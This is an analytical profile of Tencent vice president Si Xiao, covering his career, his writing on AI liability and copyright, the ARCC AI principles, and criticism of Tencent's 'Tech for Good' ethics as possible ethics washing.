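# Si Xiao: career, writings and public positions of the dean of Tencent Research Institute

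## What the published profiles say about Si Xiao's career

Si Xiao (司晓), who goes by Jason Si in English, is a Chinese doctor of law and a vice president of Tencent, the Shenzhen internet company behind the messaging app WeChat. Si is also dean of the company's in-house Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院), which studies the internet industry, law, economics and public policy. Si has written, mostly while on Tencent's staff, about copyright, the liability of online platforms, the ethics of technology and, more recently, how China should regulate artificial intelligence.

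Zhang Zhidong, Tencent's chief technology officer until 2014, co-founded the company in 1998, according to Tencent's *ZHANG Zhidong (Tony Zhang)*. In *Thoughts on Chinese Safe Harbor Rules*, Si (2014) told a copyright class at Stanford Law School that Tencent ranked second by market value among Chinese internet companies and fourth in the world. WeChat, which Tencent launched in 2011, had 650 million monthly users when Si (2015) spoke at a conference in Oxford. A company like this carries text, music and video that belong to other people and can end up in court over them, which partly explains why a copyright specialist could make a career there.

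Si's Chinese titles don't have exact English equivalents. The secretary-general (秘书长) of a Chinese institute or association usually runs its daily business, often under a chairman. The dean (院长) heads the institute, and some English sources translate the title as "director". Vice president (副总裁) is a rank in the wider Tencent group, so Si can hold it while serving as dean.

### Education and early career

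Si has a doctorate from Zhongnan University of Economics and Law (中南财经政法大学) in Wuhan. The profiles don't include the year, but Si's remarks at Stanford narrow it down. In 2006 China issued regulations on online copyright with a "safe harbour" for internet companies, which exempts a company from damages for infringing material posted by its users if it meets certain conditions, such as removing the material promptly after the copyright owner complains. Si told the class that before the regulations came out, the drafters chose three leading law schools to submit academic drafts. Si was then a second-year graduate student at Zhongnan and worked as an assistant researcher in the group that delivered one of these drafts. Si was therefore in graduate school in 2006 or shortly before, and already had the title of doctor by the time of the Stanford talk, so the degree dates from between the mid-2000s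 and 2014.

Si's dissertation was in the same field. As Si described it at Stanford, it examined when internet service providers are liable for infringement that others commit on their services (indirect infringement). One chapter dealt with people who abuse the takedown procedure by sending false complaints.

The student work on the 2006 regulations is also the only identifiable piece of legal practice in this material. Si did not say how much of the academic draft survived into the final text, and an assistant's share in it was probably small. Si held one of Tencent's senior legal posts, but the profiles contain no lawsuit, contract or regulatory case that Si handled there.

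Si worked at other internet companies between university and Tencent, possibly starting while still at university. In a speaker profile for a 2019 conference, Stanford Law School credited Si with "key positions" at NetEase (网易), a web portal and games company, at Xunlei (迅雷), best known for its download software, and at "other renowned Chinese internet companies". It did not specify the jobs, departments or years. If Si took these jobs after the second year of graduate school, they all fit into the eight or so years before 2014, a short but not impossible time for several senior posts and a doctorate. The more recent biographies start with Tencent and omit both companies.

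### Titles at Tencent, 2014 to 2026

Si already held a senior position at Tencent when the dated record begins. The introduction to the Stanford talk describes Si as Tencent's deputy general counsel and secretary-general of its Internet and Society Institute (互联网与社会研究院), the earlier name of Tencent Research Institute. That name also appears in Tencent Research Institute's *2014北大-斯坦福-牛津互联网法律政策与公共政策研讨会* (2014), the programme of a conference that Peking University Law School hosted on 22 and 23 November 2014. The programme lists Si in the session on internet governance and network neutrality, and a deputy secretary-general, Zhang Qinkun, was scheduled to speak on unfair competition cases in Chinese courts. The institute had its present name by the Oxford meeting of the same conference series a year later. Si quoted figures there up to the end of September 2015, so the speech dates from the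 last three months of that year.

The evidence for Si's later titles is a handful of biographies and bylines. *Jason Si* is an undated page from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a US non-profit. Si (2021) is an essay on digital answers to social problems, first published in *China Development Observation* (中国发展观察), a magazine under the State Council's Development Research Center. Tencent Research Institute also posted it on its website with a byline. *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践* (Si, 2024), an article on large AI models in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences*, includes an author note in Chinese and English. The most recent and longest biography is *Jason 个人信息*, which the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK Law) published in July 2026.

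| Date | Titles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Deputy general counsel of Tencent; secretary-general of the Internet and Society Institute | Si, talk at Stanford |
| November 2014 | Secretary-general of the Tencent Internet & Society Institute | Tencent Research Institute, conference programme |
| Late 2015 | Secretary-general of Tencent Research Institute; general manager of the Public Strategy Research Department | Si, speech at Oxford |
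| Undated, probably 2017 or later | Dean; vice general legal counsel; director of the Public Strategy Research Department | FOSI, profile |
| 2019 | Dean; general manager of Public Strategy Research; director of public policy | Stanford Law School, speaker profile |
| 2021, if the byline is as old as the article | Vice president; dean | Si, byline |
| September 2024 | Vice president; dean | Si, author note |
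| July 2026 | Vice president; dean | CUHK Law, profile |

This material gives no appointment dates, so each step in Si's career can only be dated to a range. He joined Tencent by 2014 at the latest, and probably some years earlier, since few companies appoint a newcomer as deputy general counsel.

Si became dean after the Oxford speech of late 2015 and no later than the Stanford conference of 2019. It is unclear whether this was a promotion. Someone else may have been dean while Si was secretary-general, or Tencent may have renamed his post.

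The FOSI page does not narrow that range, but it probably dates from 2017 or later. It describes Si as an advisor to master's students at Peking University Law School, and Si's 2024 author note dates the official invitation to supervise there to 2017. If so, Si was still one of Tencent's senior lawyers about three years after the Stanford talk, and was by then also dean.

The vice presidency is harder to date. The 2019 profile does not list the title, but the byline of the 2021 essay does, which would put the appointment between those two years. The essay cites a speech of 28 May 2021 and appeared in the magazine's fourteenth issue of that year, but the copy on the institute's website is undated, and an editor could have added or updated the author's titles after publication. Without that byline, the earliest firm evidence of the vice presidency is from September 2024.

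A biography may leave out a title that Si held, since people choose titles to suit the audience. The introduction to the Oxford speech omits deputy general counsel, a post Si held in 2014 and still held, or held again, in 2017 or later. But a speaker at a Stanford conference would want a vice presidency listed on the programme, so its absence in 2019 is some evidence that Si was not a vice president then.

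### The institute's place in the company

Guo Kaitian, a senior vice president who joined Tencent in 2002, ranked above Si at the institute. According to Tencent's *GUO Kaitian (Leon Guo)*, he led the institute's formation and chairs both it and the company's charitable foundation. Since September 2007 he has overseen public policy, legal affairs, information security, marketing and public relations, administration, building projects and procurement. Like Si, Guo studied law at Zhongnan, where he earned a bachelor's degree. There is no evidence of patronage between them beyond the shared university.

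Brent Irvin, an American lawyer who joined Tencent in 2010 from a Silicon Valley firm, headed the legal side as vice president and general counsel in 2017. Stanford Law School's *14th Annual Stanford E-Commerce Best Practices Conference* includes his biography in English and Chinese. In the English version, he oversees all legal matters, including intellectual property, litigation, privacy, compliance and "public policy". In the Chinese version, the last item is 公共战略研究, "public strategy research", the name of the department that Si ran.

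Si's two company posts in those years, deputy general counsel and head of public strategy research, both fell within Irvin's field, while Guo chaired the institute. Irvin's field also overlapped with Guo's. Si most likely reported to Irvin on legal and policy work, and Irvin either reported to Guo or worked alongside Guo. However, no biography names Si's superior, and Tencent may have arranged its reporting lines differently.

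The two versions of Irvin's biography also raise some doubt about Si's titles in 2019. Stanford's profile from that year lists Si separately as general manager of Public Strategy Research and as director of public policy. These may be the same job listed twice, if Tencent's own people translated "public strategy research" as "public policy", but they may equally have been two jobs. Either way, Si was by then working mainly on policy, and the legal title does not appear again after the FOSI page. According to CUHK Law, Si is now in charge of Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology.

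From 2015 at the latest, Si led both the institute, which publishes research for the public, and a department that worked on policy for the company. The articles Si wrote as dean may be careful scholarship, and some of the legal writing has to be judged as scholarship, but Si had a professional interest in how the questions they addressed were answered.

### Academic and professional posts

Si has never given up the university side, and the list of posts has grown with the years. All of them are part-time appointments next to the job at Tencent. CUHK Law has the following as current in July 2026:

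- industry professor at Zhongnan, a title that Chinese universities give to practitioners from business;
- distinguished senior research fellow at the University of Hong Kong and at the Chinese University of Hong Kong;
- industry doctoral supervisor at Tsinghua University's School of Social Sciences;
- supervisor of master's students at Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management and at Peking University Law School;
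- vice chairman of the China Industrial Internet Development Alliance, with a seat on the council of the China Law Society and an executive seat on that of the Copyright Society of China.

Of these roles, only the supervision at Peking University has a stated starting year, 2017. The 2024 author note already listed his seats on the China Law Society, the Copyright Society and the industrial internet alliance. Its English wording differs ("Executive Director" for the Copyright Society, "Deputy Director" for the alliance), but the posts appear to be the same.

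The 2026 profile omits three positions that appeared in the 2019 profile: president of the Shenzhen Copyright Association, member of a group called the Information Society 50 Forum, and senior research fellow at the International Copyright Research Center of the NCAC, China's national copyright authority. The author note of September 2024 still listed the Shenzhen presidency. Si may have left all three positions, or may have cut them to make room for more prestigious ones.

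The FOSI and 2019 profiles describe Si as a current visiting scholar at Stanford Law School, while the English texts of 2024 and 2026 describe the position as a past one. The 2014 talk was a separate, single guest appearance in a class taught by the copyright scholar Paul Goldstein, who had invited Si.

### Who wrote the profiles

The eight entries in the table are not eight independent sources. The FOSI page and Stanford's 2019 profile share whole sentences, including the unusual statement that Si's experience helps to "cut deep into those often fast-changing structures and practices" of the industry. Si or Tencent almost certainly supplied the text, and the two American institutions printed it with small changes to the titles. Part of it, the "unique combination of both academic and practical experiences", also appears in the 2024 author note.

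The Hong Kong profile also looks like a supplied text. Its heading means "Jason personal information", a plausible name for a file sent to a conference organiser, and the claim that Si has broad academic and industry influence appears twice in nearly the same words. The remaining entries come from the institute's website.

This does little harm for job titles. Tencent decides who its vice presidents are, and Si and Tencent are best placed to know whether Si was dean in 2019. A false title on a law school's website or in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences would also be embarrassing and easy to spot. Claims about university posts are a little less reliable when they rest on Si's own account, except where the university published the information itself, as the Chinese University of Hong Kong did for its fellowship.

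Supplied texts are much weaker evidence of what Si did in these posts, and how well, than of the job titles. "Key positions" at NetEase could mean head of the legal department or a junior job with an important client. The same kind of text is the source for the claims that Si initiated Tech for Good (科技向善), the institute's project on the social use of technology, and is among China's most-cited scholars. Neither claim follows from the job titles, however well attested those are.

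## Legal articles, books and research projects

In 2017 Si and Cao Jianfeng published *论人工智能的民事责任* ("On civil liability for artificial intelligence") in that year's fifth issue of the law journal *Science of Law* (法律科学). The article is about who should pay when an AI system injures someone, and its subtitle names two test cases, self-driving cars and intelligent robots. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*, Cao was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute from 2015 to 2026 and now teaches at Shenzhen University Law School. Si's name comes first, but Si ran the institute where Cao worked, so the order is weak evidence of who wrote what.

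The field was still small. In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, a study of whether robots can be legal persons, Feng Jie (2019) counted only two published Chinese papers directly on that subject, plus a master's thesis and four conference papers. *Science of Law* helped the field grow. Its fifth issue of 2017 also had articles on AI by Wu Handong, Yi Jiming, Wang Qian and Liang Zhiwen, the last three about copyright.

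### Who pays for a crash

In *人工智能民事主体资格论*, a survey of the debate on legal personhood for AI, Shi Guanbin (2019) summarizes Si and Cao's recommendation in one sentence. Because self-driving cars pose distinctive risks, they argued, the law should create a special compulsory insurance for them and require carmakers to buy it. Shi does not report how Si and Cao reached this conclusion or which other remedies they considered. Other Chinese lawyers wrote at length about the problem they were addressing.

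Liability for an accident usually depends on whether someone was careless. If software was driving, the person behind the wheel may have done nothing wrong. Product liability makes the producer pay for harm caused by a defect, whether or not the producer was careless. This rule was in Article 41 of China's Tort Liability Law in 2017 and moved to the Civil Code in 2021. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, which Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020), in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, consider very hard when the defect lies in the design of an AI system.

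Suppose a car hits a cyclist while driving itself at "level 3" automation, where the system drives but the person in the seat must take over on request. Shi reports one reading of existing law under which the driver is at fault and pays if they did not react to a request, but the manufacturer pays under Article 41 if the system never made one. The cyclist would therefore have to sue a different party depending on whether a warning went off inside the car, even though the injuries are the same.

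Some of the writers Shi cites read the law differently. One would never hold the driver liable, at any level of automation, because the manufacturer has to guarantee that the whole car works. Another objects that so much product liability would discourage manufacturers from selling self-driving cars at all. A third worries that the cyclist may get nothing if the claim against the manufacturer fails, and would combine compulsory insurance with the ordinary rules on motor accidents and defective products.

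Under Si and Cao's proposal, the carmaker would already have bought a policy for the car, and the cyclist would claim on it. It is unclear from Shi's summary whether the insurer must pay for any injury the car causes while driving itself, or only when the carmaker is legally liable. In the first case, the cyclist no longer needs to prove a defect or find out about the warning. In the second, the cyclist has the same case to prove as before, and gains only the assurance that there is money to collect. If the loss is one million yuan and the policy limit is 600,000, another rule is needed to determine who pays the remaining 400,000.

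Ning and Li want to make the designers of AI systems liable without fault and to reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant must show that the design was sound. Hong Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would keep fault as the general rule, because calling an activity "high-risk" does not by itself justify liability without fault. That may be fairer to a careful manufacturer, but the cyclist would still have to show that someone was at fault. Of these proposals, insurance seems best for the cyclist, provided that it pays without proof of a defect.

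Tencent has an indirect interest in the answer. It does not make cars, so requiring carmakers to buy insurance would cost it less than Ning and Li's rule, which could apply to any company that designs driving software, though carmakers could pass part of the insurance cost on to their suppliers. This is not evidence that Si and Cao chose their remedy to benefit Tencent.

### Legal personhood for robots

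Some lawyers proposed making the robot itself liable. The law already treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and a robot could have a similar status. In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering an "electronic personality" for the most autonomous robots, and the idea soon had Chinese supporters. Shi lists many authors as for or against the idea, and puts Si and Cao in neither group.

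Wu Handong rejected the idea in the same issue of *Science of Law*, arguing that a robot is neither a living human being nor, like a company, a group of human beings with a will of its own. Feng Jie argued in more detail that a legal person must be able to understand rights and duties and act on them, and that the law must have a good reason to grant the status. A company meets both conditions because people act for it and because its separate status limits its investors' losses, which is useful to the investors and to those who deal with the company. In Feng's view, a robot can learn that one action brings a penalty and another does not, much as a chimpanzee can, but it does not grasp that something is forbidden. Feng also rejected the comparison with a company because robots, though made by people, do not consist of them.

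Feng Jie then asks where the compensation would come from, which is the question relevant to Si and Cao's argument. The owner, user or manufacturer could pay directly, set up a compensation fund, or buy compulsory insurance, with a fund for whatever the policy does not cover. In each case people or companies pay, so the robot does not need to be treated as a person. Personhood could even leave victims worse off. Feng Jie imagines a pet owner who sets aside a sum as the animal's "own" property and, after it bites someone, refuses to pay more than that. A manufacturer could do the same with a robot.

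Shi disagrees with Feng Jie on the theory. Infants can't understand duties either, yet they are legal persons, so Shi sees no objection in principle to giving robots a limited legal status. In Shi's design, compulsory insurance would act like a company's registered capital, providing the first money to pay victims. Once the policy had paid out, the owner would have to insure the robot again before it could go back to work. But Shi thinks existing law is still adequate and these changes aren't urgent.

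Feng Jue's *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* describes a proposal by Xu Zhongyuan to give smart cars a limited, "instrumental" personhood. Manufacturers, developers and drivers would pay into a fund for the car, and the car would answer for accidents out of that fund. Shi is therefore not quite right that no scholar seems to have proposed personhood as the answer to self-driving accidents. Feng Jue opposes the proposal. A fund or an insurance policy can pay the cyclist without making the car a person, so the case against personhood does not affect Si and Cao's proposal for cars. Whether it affects what they wrote about robots depends on an argument that Shi does not report.

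### Liu Yanhong's charge of false problems

In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), Liu Yanhong, a law professor at Southeast University, attacked the whole wave of legal research on AI. Liu accused Chinese lawyers of labelling ordinary machines "AI", inventing problems and offering policy advice in place of legal analysis. Some had even treated theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China had its first cash machine in 1987. Liu suspected that AI attracted them partly because fashionable subjects bring many citations.

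The debate on personhood is Liu's main example of a false problem. Much of it started from Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017 and that Liu regards as a publicity stunt. Feng Jie opens with the death of a worker killed by a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, presenting it as a sign of the risks of AI. Liu is just as scornful of this example, which heሴ sees as an ordinary industrial accident involving an automatic machine.

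Liu does not name Si and Cao, and the criticism fits only part of their subject. The question of who pays when a self-driving car hits someone matters even if no machine ever has a will of its own. Liu accepts that lawyers must work out how old rules apply to new situations, including how technology changes the care that people owe one another. Liu mentions compulsory insurance only to argue that it can't show that the AI itself is liable, because the money would still come from people. Si and Cao, as Shi reports their proposal, don't claim otherwise. Liu's complaint about policy advice is harder to dismiss, since a new insurance scheme is a recommendation to the legislature, and Si ran a policy department. But giving policy advice is a fault only if every law article is supposed to interpret existing rules.

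A year earlier, Wang Liming (2018) had taken nearly the opposite view in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*. Wang argued that AI required changes to the rules on personality rights, data, intellectual property and tort, and that the drafters of the Civil Code should leave room for them. Shi answered Liu directly and took a position between Liu's and Wang's. Shi thought it would be foolish to write laws for a future superintelligence, but that accidents with self-driving cars, copyright in AI output and the protection of privacy are real problems that lawyers have to solve. Shi's argument is the stronger one, at least on self-driving cars.

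### Copyright and Tencent's own case

Tencent has a much more direct stake in copyright. Si's dissertation deals with disputes over what users upload, where Tencent is the likely defendant and benefits if platforms' duties are narrow. Tencent has also sued over AI-written text. It brought a case against Yingxun, a Shanghai company, over an article produced by Tencent's writing program Dreamwriter, and a district court in Shenzhen ruled that the article was a work under copyright law. Li Yu (2023), in *中国におけるAI生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察*, calls this the first Chinese judgment to treat an AI-written text as a work. The court considered the text's form and how it was produced, and gave the rights to Tencent as a company.

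Courts in Beijing had ruled differently in a case about an automatically generated data report. As Xu Yongjun, Bian Minxi and Han Qiming explain in *AI生成作品的著作权探讨*, the Beijing Internet Court found the report original but refused to protect it, because only a natural person can create a work, and the appeal court agreed. Liu also called copyright in AI output one of the false problems, because a program that assembles words has nothing to express. That is a possible answer to the copyright question, and close to the one the Beijing courts gave, but the question can hardly be a false one when courts in two cities disagree about it.

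On 27 November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in a dispute over a picture that a man named Li had made with AI software and posted online. Someone else had removed the watermark and republished it. According to Chen Yuwen (2024) in *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題*, the court recognised for the first time that a person can, under certain conditions, hold copyright in a picture made with an AI model. Scholars had been moving towards the same position. In *生成式AI的作品认定与版权归属*, Cong Lixian and Li Yonglin (2023) described the mainstream view as being that AI is a tool with which people create, and that the result should be judged by what it looks like. They also wanted more freedom to mine existing texts and data.

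*奇点来临* ("The singularity arrives"), a 2023 article attributed to Si on copyright after ChatGPT, belongs to this debate. CUHK Law lists *Exploration and Free Views* (探索与争鸣) among the journals Si has written for but gives no article titles, and the article's title alone does not show which side Si took. Cong and Li favour protection for AI output and freer use of existing works. Tencent could gain from the first because it had won the Dreamwriter case, and from the second because it develops AI models.

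### Books, an index and a citation ranking

The institute's 2017 book on AI as a national strategy, *人工智能：国家人工智能战略行动抓手* (also published in English), is weaker evidence of Si's own views than the liability article. Si was running the institute at the time, but that does not establish that Si wrote the book. The CUHK Law profile credits Si with monographs, book series and dozens of research reports but does not mention this book, which would be odd if Si had written much of it.

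The profile is more exact about Si's role in two other projects. Si "organized the compilation" of the Digital China Index, which sounds more like managing the project than choosing the indicators and doing the calculations. Si is also editor-in-chief of the journal *Internet Frontiers* (互联网前沿), a role that brings influence over the field through the choice of what to publish, though it is not research.

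CUHK Law also says that CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, recognises Si as a "Top 1% Highly Cited Scholar", but gives no year or field. The Berggruen Institute, by contrast, specifies that CNKI named Cao a top 1% scholar in law in both 2024 and 2025. The field matters because the top 1% of all authors in a database is a much larger group than the top 1% in law, and the year matters because rankings can change annually. The claim about Si remains unconfirmed without a CNKI list that includes him.

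A high citation count is still plausible, because Si and Cao wrote about AI liability just before the surge in publications that Shi describes from 2017, and early articles on a popular subject tend to collect citations. But a high count would show only that other scholars mention Si's work, not that they are persuaded by it. Shi's survey, for example, mentions the 2017 article in one sentence, in a list of competing proposals, and this counts as one citation, just as a chapter of close discussion would.

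## Essays and speeches on technology ethics, 2015 to 2021

### Internet Plus

At Oxford in late 2015, Si spoke about "Internet Plus" (互联网+), a phrase that Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, used for the relationship between the internet and older industries. The Chinese government had adopted it as a national strategy, and Premier Li Keqiang spoke of combining mobile internet, cloud computing and big data with manufacturing. Si said the plan had two "true missions" beyond business. He said mobile internet could fix China's inefficient public services and reduce poverty and inequality.

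His main example of a better public service was paying traffic fines in Wuhan. Drivers used to go back and forth between the bank and the traffic police, which could take hours or days. After the police opened an account on WeChat, a driver could pay in 60 seconds. According to Si, this saved up to 1.4 million hours a year and freed 300 police officers from routine work. He gave no source for the figures and did not say whose hours they were. Three hundred officers working 2,000 hours a year would account for only 600,000 hours, so most of the saving must have gone to drivers. If paying a fine used to take a driver two hours, the drivers' share would require at least 400,000 fines a year, which is believable in a city of about ten million people.

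Si also said that the number of public-service accounts on WeChat had doubled from 40,000 in 2014 to 80,000 by September 2015. The accounts averaged 36,000 active followers, meaning people who had used the account at least once in three months. Si multiplied the two numbers to get at least 3 billion interactions a quarter, though the product is 2.88 billion. This figure measures traffic, and people may have contacted an account without getting what they needed. Mobile phones account for 80% of online payments in the institute's Chinese version of the speech but 60% in its English version, so the speech's figures need checking before reuse.

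The evidence on poverty was much thinner. Si showed a video from Tongguan, where people had sung for pleasure for hundreds of years and could now earn money from it. He did not say how much they earned. He also did not discuss any harm Internet Plus might do, for example to people without smartphones, or to the privacy of people who use a private company's app to deal with the police and hospitals.

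### Tech for Good

Tencent Research Institute paid more attention to harm in Tech for Good, a project it dates to 2017. The institute states on its English web page *Tech for Good* that new technology should benefit most people and that companies should take responsibility for preventing its misuse. The Oxford speech included only the first point. The project included an annual forum, surveys, studies of how technology affects users and society, and a prize called the WeInnovate Award.

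CUHK Law says that Si "initiated" the project. The institute's page does not mention Si and opens with a line from Tencent co-founder Zhang Zhidong (Tony Zhang), who calls Tech for Good a "product ability". Zhang presumably meant that doing good is part of making a good product, not just charity. Both accounts can be true, since Si was running the institute in 2017 and could start a project there, and a co-founder's support would have made it more influential inside the company. But "initiated" does not mean that Si invented the phrase "Tech for Good" or persuaded Tencent to adopt it.

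It was Ma who publicly made the project's name a company slogan. According to the news site Huanqiu, he told a conference on digital China on 6 May 2019 that he hoped Tech for Good would become Tencent's vision and mission. Coco Feng's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference* dates the adoption to the company's 21st anniversary that year.

Tencent's executives meant different things by it. According to the marketing news service WARC, Seng Yee Lau, a senior vice president, told the *Financial Times* in 2019 that the idea came from a philosophy in which good comes from within the individual and governments do not enforce it. Si, a lawyer, gave governments a much larger role.

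*科技向善：大科技时代的最优选* (roughly "Tech for Good: the best choice in the age of big tech"), a book named after the project, came out around 2020. CUHK Law does not mention it, so Si's part in it is unconfirmed, and the essays he signed are better evidence of his views.

### Four principles for AI

In May 2019, the same month as Ma's speech, the World Economic Forum published Si's essay *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*. Despite its title, the essay is mostly about ordinary failures. Si argued that a system can do serious damage even when no human or machine intends harm. His examples included a face-recognition app that labelled African Americans as gorillas, another that identified 28 members of the US Congress as wanted criminals, and an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

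Si credits the essay's framework to Ma, who proposed in late 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. According to Tencent Research Institute, Si "translated and elaborated" these principles as ARCC, which sounds like "ark", on the grounds that AI needs an "ethical ark" just as civilisation once needed Noah's.

*Available* means that AI should reach people whom earlier technology left out, such as the elderly, the disabled and the half of the world still offline. Si's example is Miying, a Tencent system that screens medical images for cancer and refers suspicious cases to specialists. He wrote that it was working with radiologists in hundreds of local hospitals and had detected hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases. He did not say how many of these patients turned out to have cancer, or how many cancers the system missed. Si also put fairness under this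 heading, citing a Microsoft chatbot that became vulgar after learning from bad data. The placement is odd, since a system can be open to everyone and still treat some people worse than others.

Si used Tencent's own self-driving system as his example of *reliable*. It had covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before it got a licence for public roads in Shenzhen. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is about twenty hours of driving, which is very little evidence of safety. Because Tencent was developing driving software, it also had a fairly direct stake in who pays for a crash, the subject of Si's 2017 article with Cao. Si added privacy to this principle because developers had sometimes trained AI on personal data without people's consent.

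A car crash also illustrates *comprehensible*. A deep neural network has layers of calculation between its input and output that even its developers cannot interpret, so it may take investigators years to find out why an algorithm failed. Si thought regulators needed the technical details and users needed a plain explanation of the decisions that affect them, but he did not ask companies to publish their algorithms. He also wanted companies to have a duty to tell customers what a system is for, how it works, and what its limits and effects are.

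### Extinction and human control

The last principle, *controllable*, means that human beings must "always" be in charge. Si discussed it in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the fear that it might wipe out humanity. He did not illustrate the principle with a product or an accident.

Si thought that this fear should not stop people from developing AI. He thought the benefits should "substantially outweigh" the risks, and that developers should take precautions against risks they can foresee. Weighing benefits against risks works for cancer screening, where a hospital can compare the tumours found with the false alarms. It is much less useful for extinction, because nobody knows the probability and the loss would wipe out every benefit.

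Si's two demands can also conflict. For example, a system might offer enormous benefits only if nobody could switch it off. Comparing the benefits and risks might favour building it, but the rule that humans stay in charge would forbid it. Si did not say which demand should take priority, though the word "always" suggests the rule should.

The institute's page on ARCC also lists a "precautionary principle", under which any future AGI must serve the interests of humanity. *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a set of slides from Tencent Research Institute, uses the weaker heading "precautionary measures". A precautionary principle normally means holding back from a serious danger even before anyone has proved it, while "measures" could mean almost anything. The slides do, however, add that humans take responsibility for AI, which the page does not mention.

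### A spectrum of rules

The essay ends with Si's own proposal, a "spectrum of rules". Ethical principles such as ARCC are at the soft end, together with social conventions and self-regulation. Next come binding standards and regulations, then criminal law for people who use AI maliciously, and finally international law. For a self-driving car, a company's promise to test thoroughly would be self-regulation, a licensing rule for public roads would be a binding regulation, and a prison sentence for someone who used the car as a weapon would fall under criminal law. For international law, Si cites the campaign for a United Nations convention on lethal autonomous weapons.

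The order is only roughly one of strength, since a treaty binds only the states that join it and a company may have more to fear from a domestic regulation. Si also gave no test for when a voluntary rule should become law, which is what a legislator would most need to know. He expected new laws for AI but did not say what they should contain, a question he took up in detail only later.

### The charge of ethics washing

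When the technology news site TechNode republished Si's essay in May 2019, it added a note at the end advertising a TechNode conference. In the note, TechNode asked whether Chinese technology leaders' talk of safe AI was "ethics washing", which means publishing ethical principles to look responsible, and perhaps to keep regulators away, without changing much.

Si's examples give some grounds for suspicion. The companies he names in connection with failures (Uber, Facebook and Microsoft) are all American, while both of the Tencent products are success stories. Tencent also argued for light regulation of deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos made with AI. Its white paper on AI urged regulators to "be prudent" about them, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*.

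The investment manager Federated Hermes describes more serious complaints in *Tencent case study* (2023), its account of almost five years of talks with the company. It cites a low score from Ranking Digital Rights, which rates technology companies, and reports of inappropriate surveillance of WeChat accounts registered to foreign users. Tencent had also not published regular reports on government requests for user data.

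The best defense of Si is that the essay calls for regulations, criminal law and treaties, which someone who wanted to keep regulators away would hardly propose. But the proposals required little of Tencent, because the only specific new obligation was a duty to inform customers.

The best defence of Tencent is that ARCC changed how its staff work. Federated Hermes reports that in 2023 Tencent introduced an AI data policy, guided by the four principles, that requires all its businesses to limit the data they use. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) also describes joint reviews by technical and legal staff before a product launch, and "red-teaming", in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Tencent's cloud business is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

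Most of this is Tencent's own account, and Tencent also fact-checked the Federated Hermes study. The certificate covers a management system and does not show that any particular model is safe. China's law on personal information would have required some of the data rules anyway, so it is hard to tell how much ARCC contributed. The charge of ethics washing is therefore harder to dismiss for Tencent than for Si's essay, especially when the state asks for user data. Tencent's published policy is to comply with a government order after checking that it is valid, and ARCC does not require otherwise.

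### What became of the four principles

Tencent no longer uses the four terms as its AI principles. They were still in its report for 2024, but the report for 2025, published in April 2026, has five "Responsible AI Principles" instead, which are also on Tencent's website. In them, the company says that AI should always serve humanity. It also says that it manages risks such as privacy breaches and unfair algorithms, has "safety red lines" and a system for responding to emergencies, tells users what AI can and cannot do, and works with others on technical standards.

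The risk management and the red lines still cover reliability. Comprehensibility is now limited to telling users about a system's abilities and limits, without a promise to explain its decisions. Availability is no longer included, because none of the five principles mentions the elderly, the disabled or people who are offline. Human control is also missing, unless "serve humanity" is meant to cover it.

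It is also harder to hold Tencent to the new principles. Most of them describe what the company says it already does, whereas Ma's four terms described what an AI system should be like, so an outsider could at least ask whether a product matched them. The slogan has lasted better than the acronym. In a section heading of its *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025* (2025), Tencent calls "AI for good" the necessary extension of Tech for Good.

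### Can profit and social value be united?

Si's 2021 article on digital social innovation came out in a difficult year for Chinese internet companies. Feng reported that regulators had announced 22 fines of 500,000 yuan each, five of them against Tencent over merger deals. In April, Tencent had promised 50 billion yuan (US$7.66 billion) for "sustainable social value innovation", according to Shine's *Tencent's big social welfare bid*. In a May speech that Si quotes, President Xi Jinping called for a culture of 科技向善, the same four characters as Tencent's slogan.

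Ma published his own text on Tech for Good that November. Pekingnology, the newsletter that translated it in *Pony Ma explains his "CBS" vision for Tencent*, warned readers of "too much corporate PR perfume". Si's article is drier and reads more like a literature review, with fourteen notes. He cites a definition of social innovation as a new solution to a social problem that works better than existing ones and mainly benefits society rather than individuals. It becomes digital social innovation when innovators, users and communities use digital technology to develop it together. Si treats Tech for Good as another term for digital social innovation.

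Si argues that people long left social innovation mostly to non-profit organisations, which had too little money to spread what worked. Companies can fill the gap, especially technology companies, because digital services become more useful as more people join (network effects). He admits that making social innovation one of a company's basic principles seems to conflict with maximising profit, but argues that the company would then take into account its effects on outsiders (externalities) and gain a lasting competitive advantage. In this way, commercial logic and social value can form an "organic unity" (有机统一).

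Si's argument is weak where it moves from externalities to competitive advantage. It works for Wuhan's traffic fines, where drivers and the police saved time and Tencent gave people another reason to use WeChat. But if Tencent cuts the hours that children can spend on its games, the children may sleep better while Tencent loses the money they would have spent, and a rival without such a limit may win them over. Taking the harm into account makes the company poorer unless parents, investors or regulators reward it, and Si does not explain why they would.

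Si's evidence does not show that social innovation usually pays for itself. He names Danone, BASF and Tencent as companies that have moved towards it, but gives no figures for their profits or for the problems they solved. The sums he cites are public money: €29.7 billion from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and a US$50 million fund set up under President Obama. Social innovation would hardly need so much government support if it usually paid for itself.

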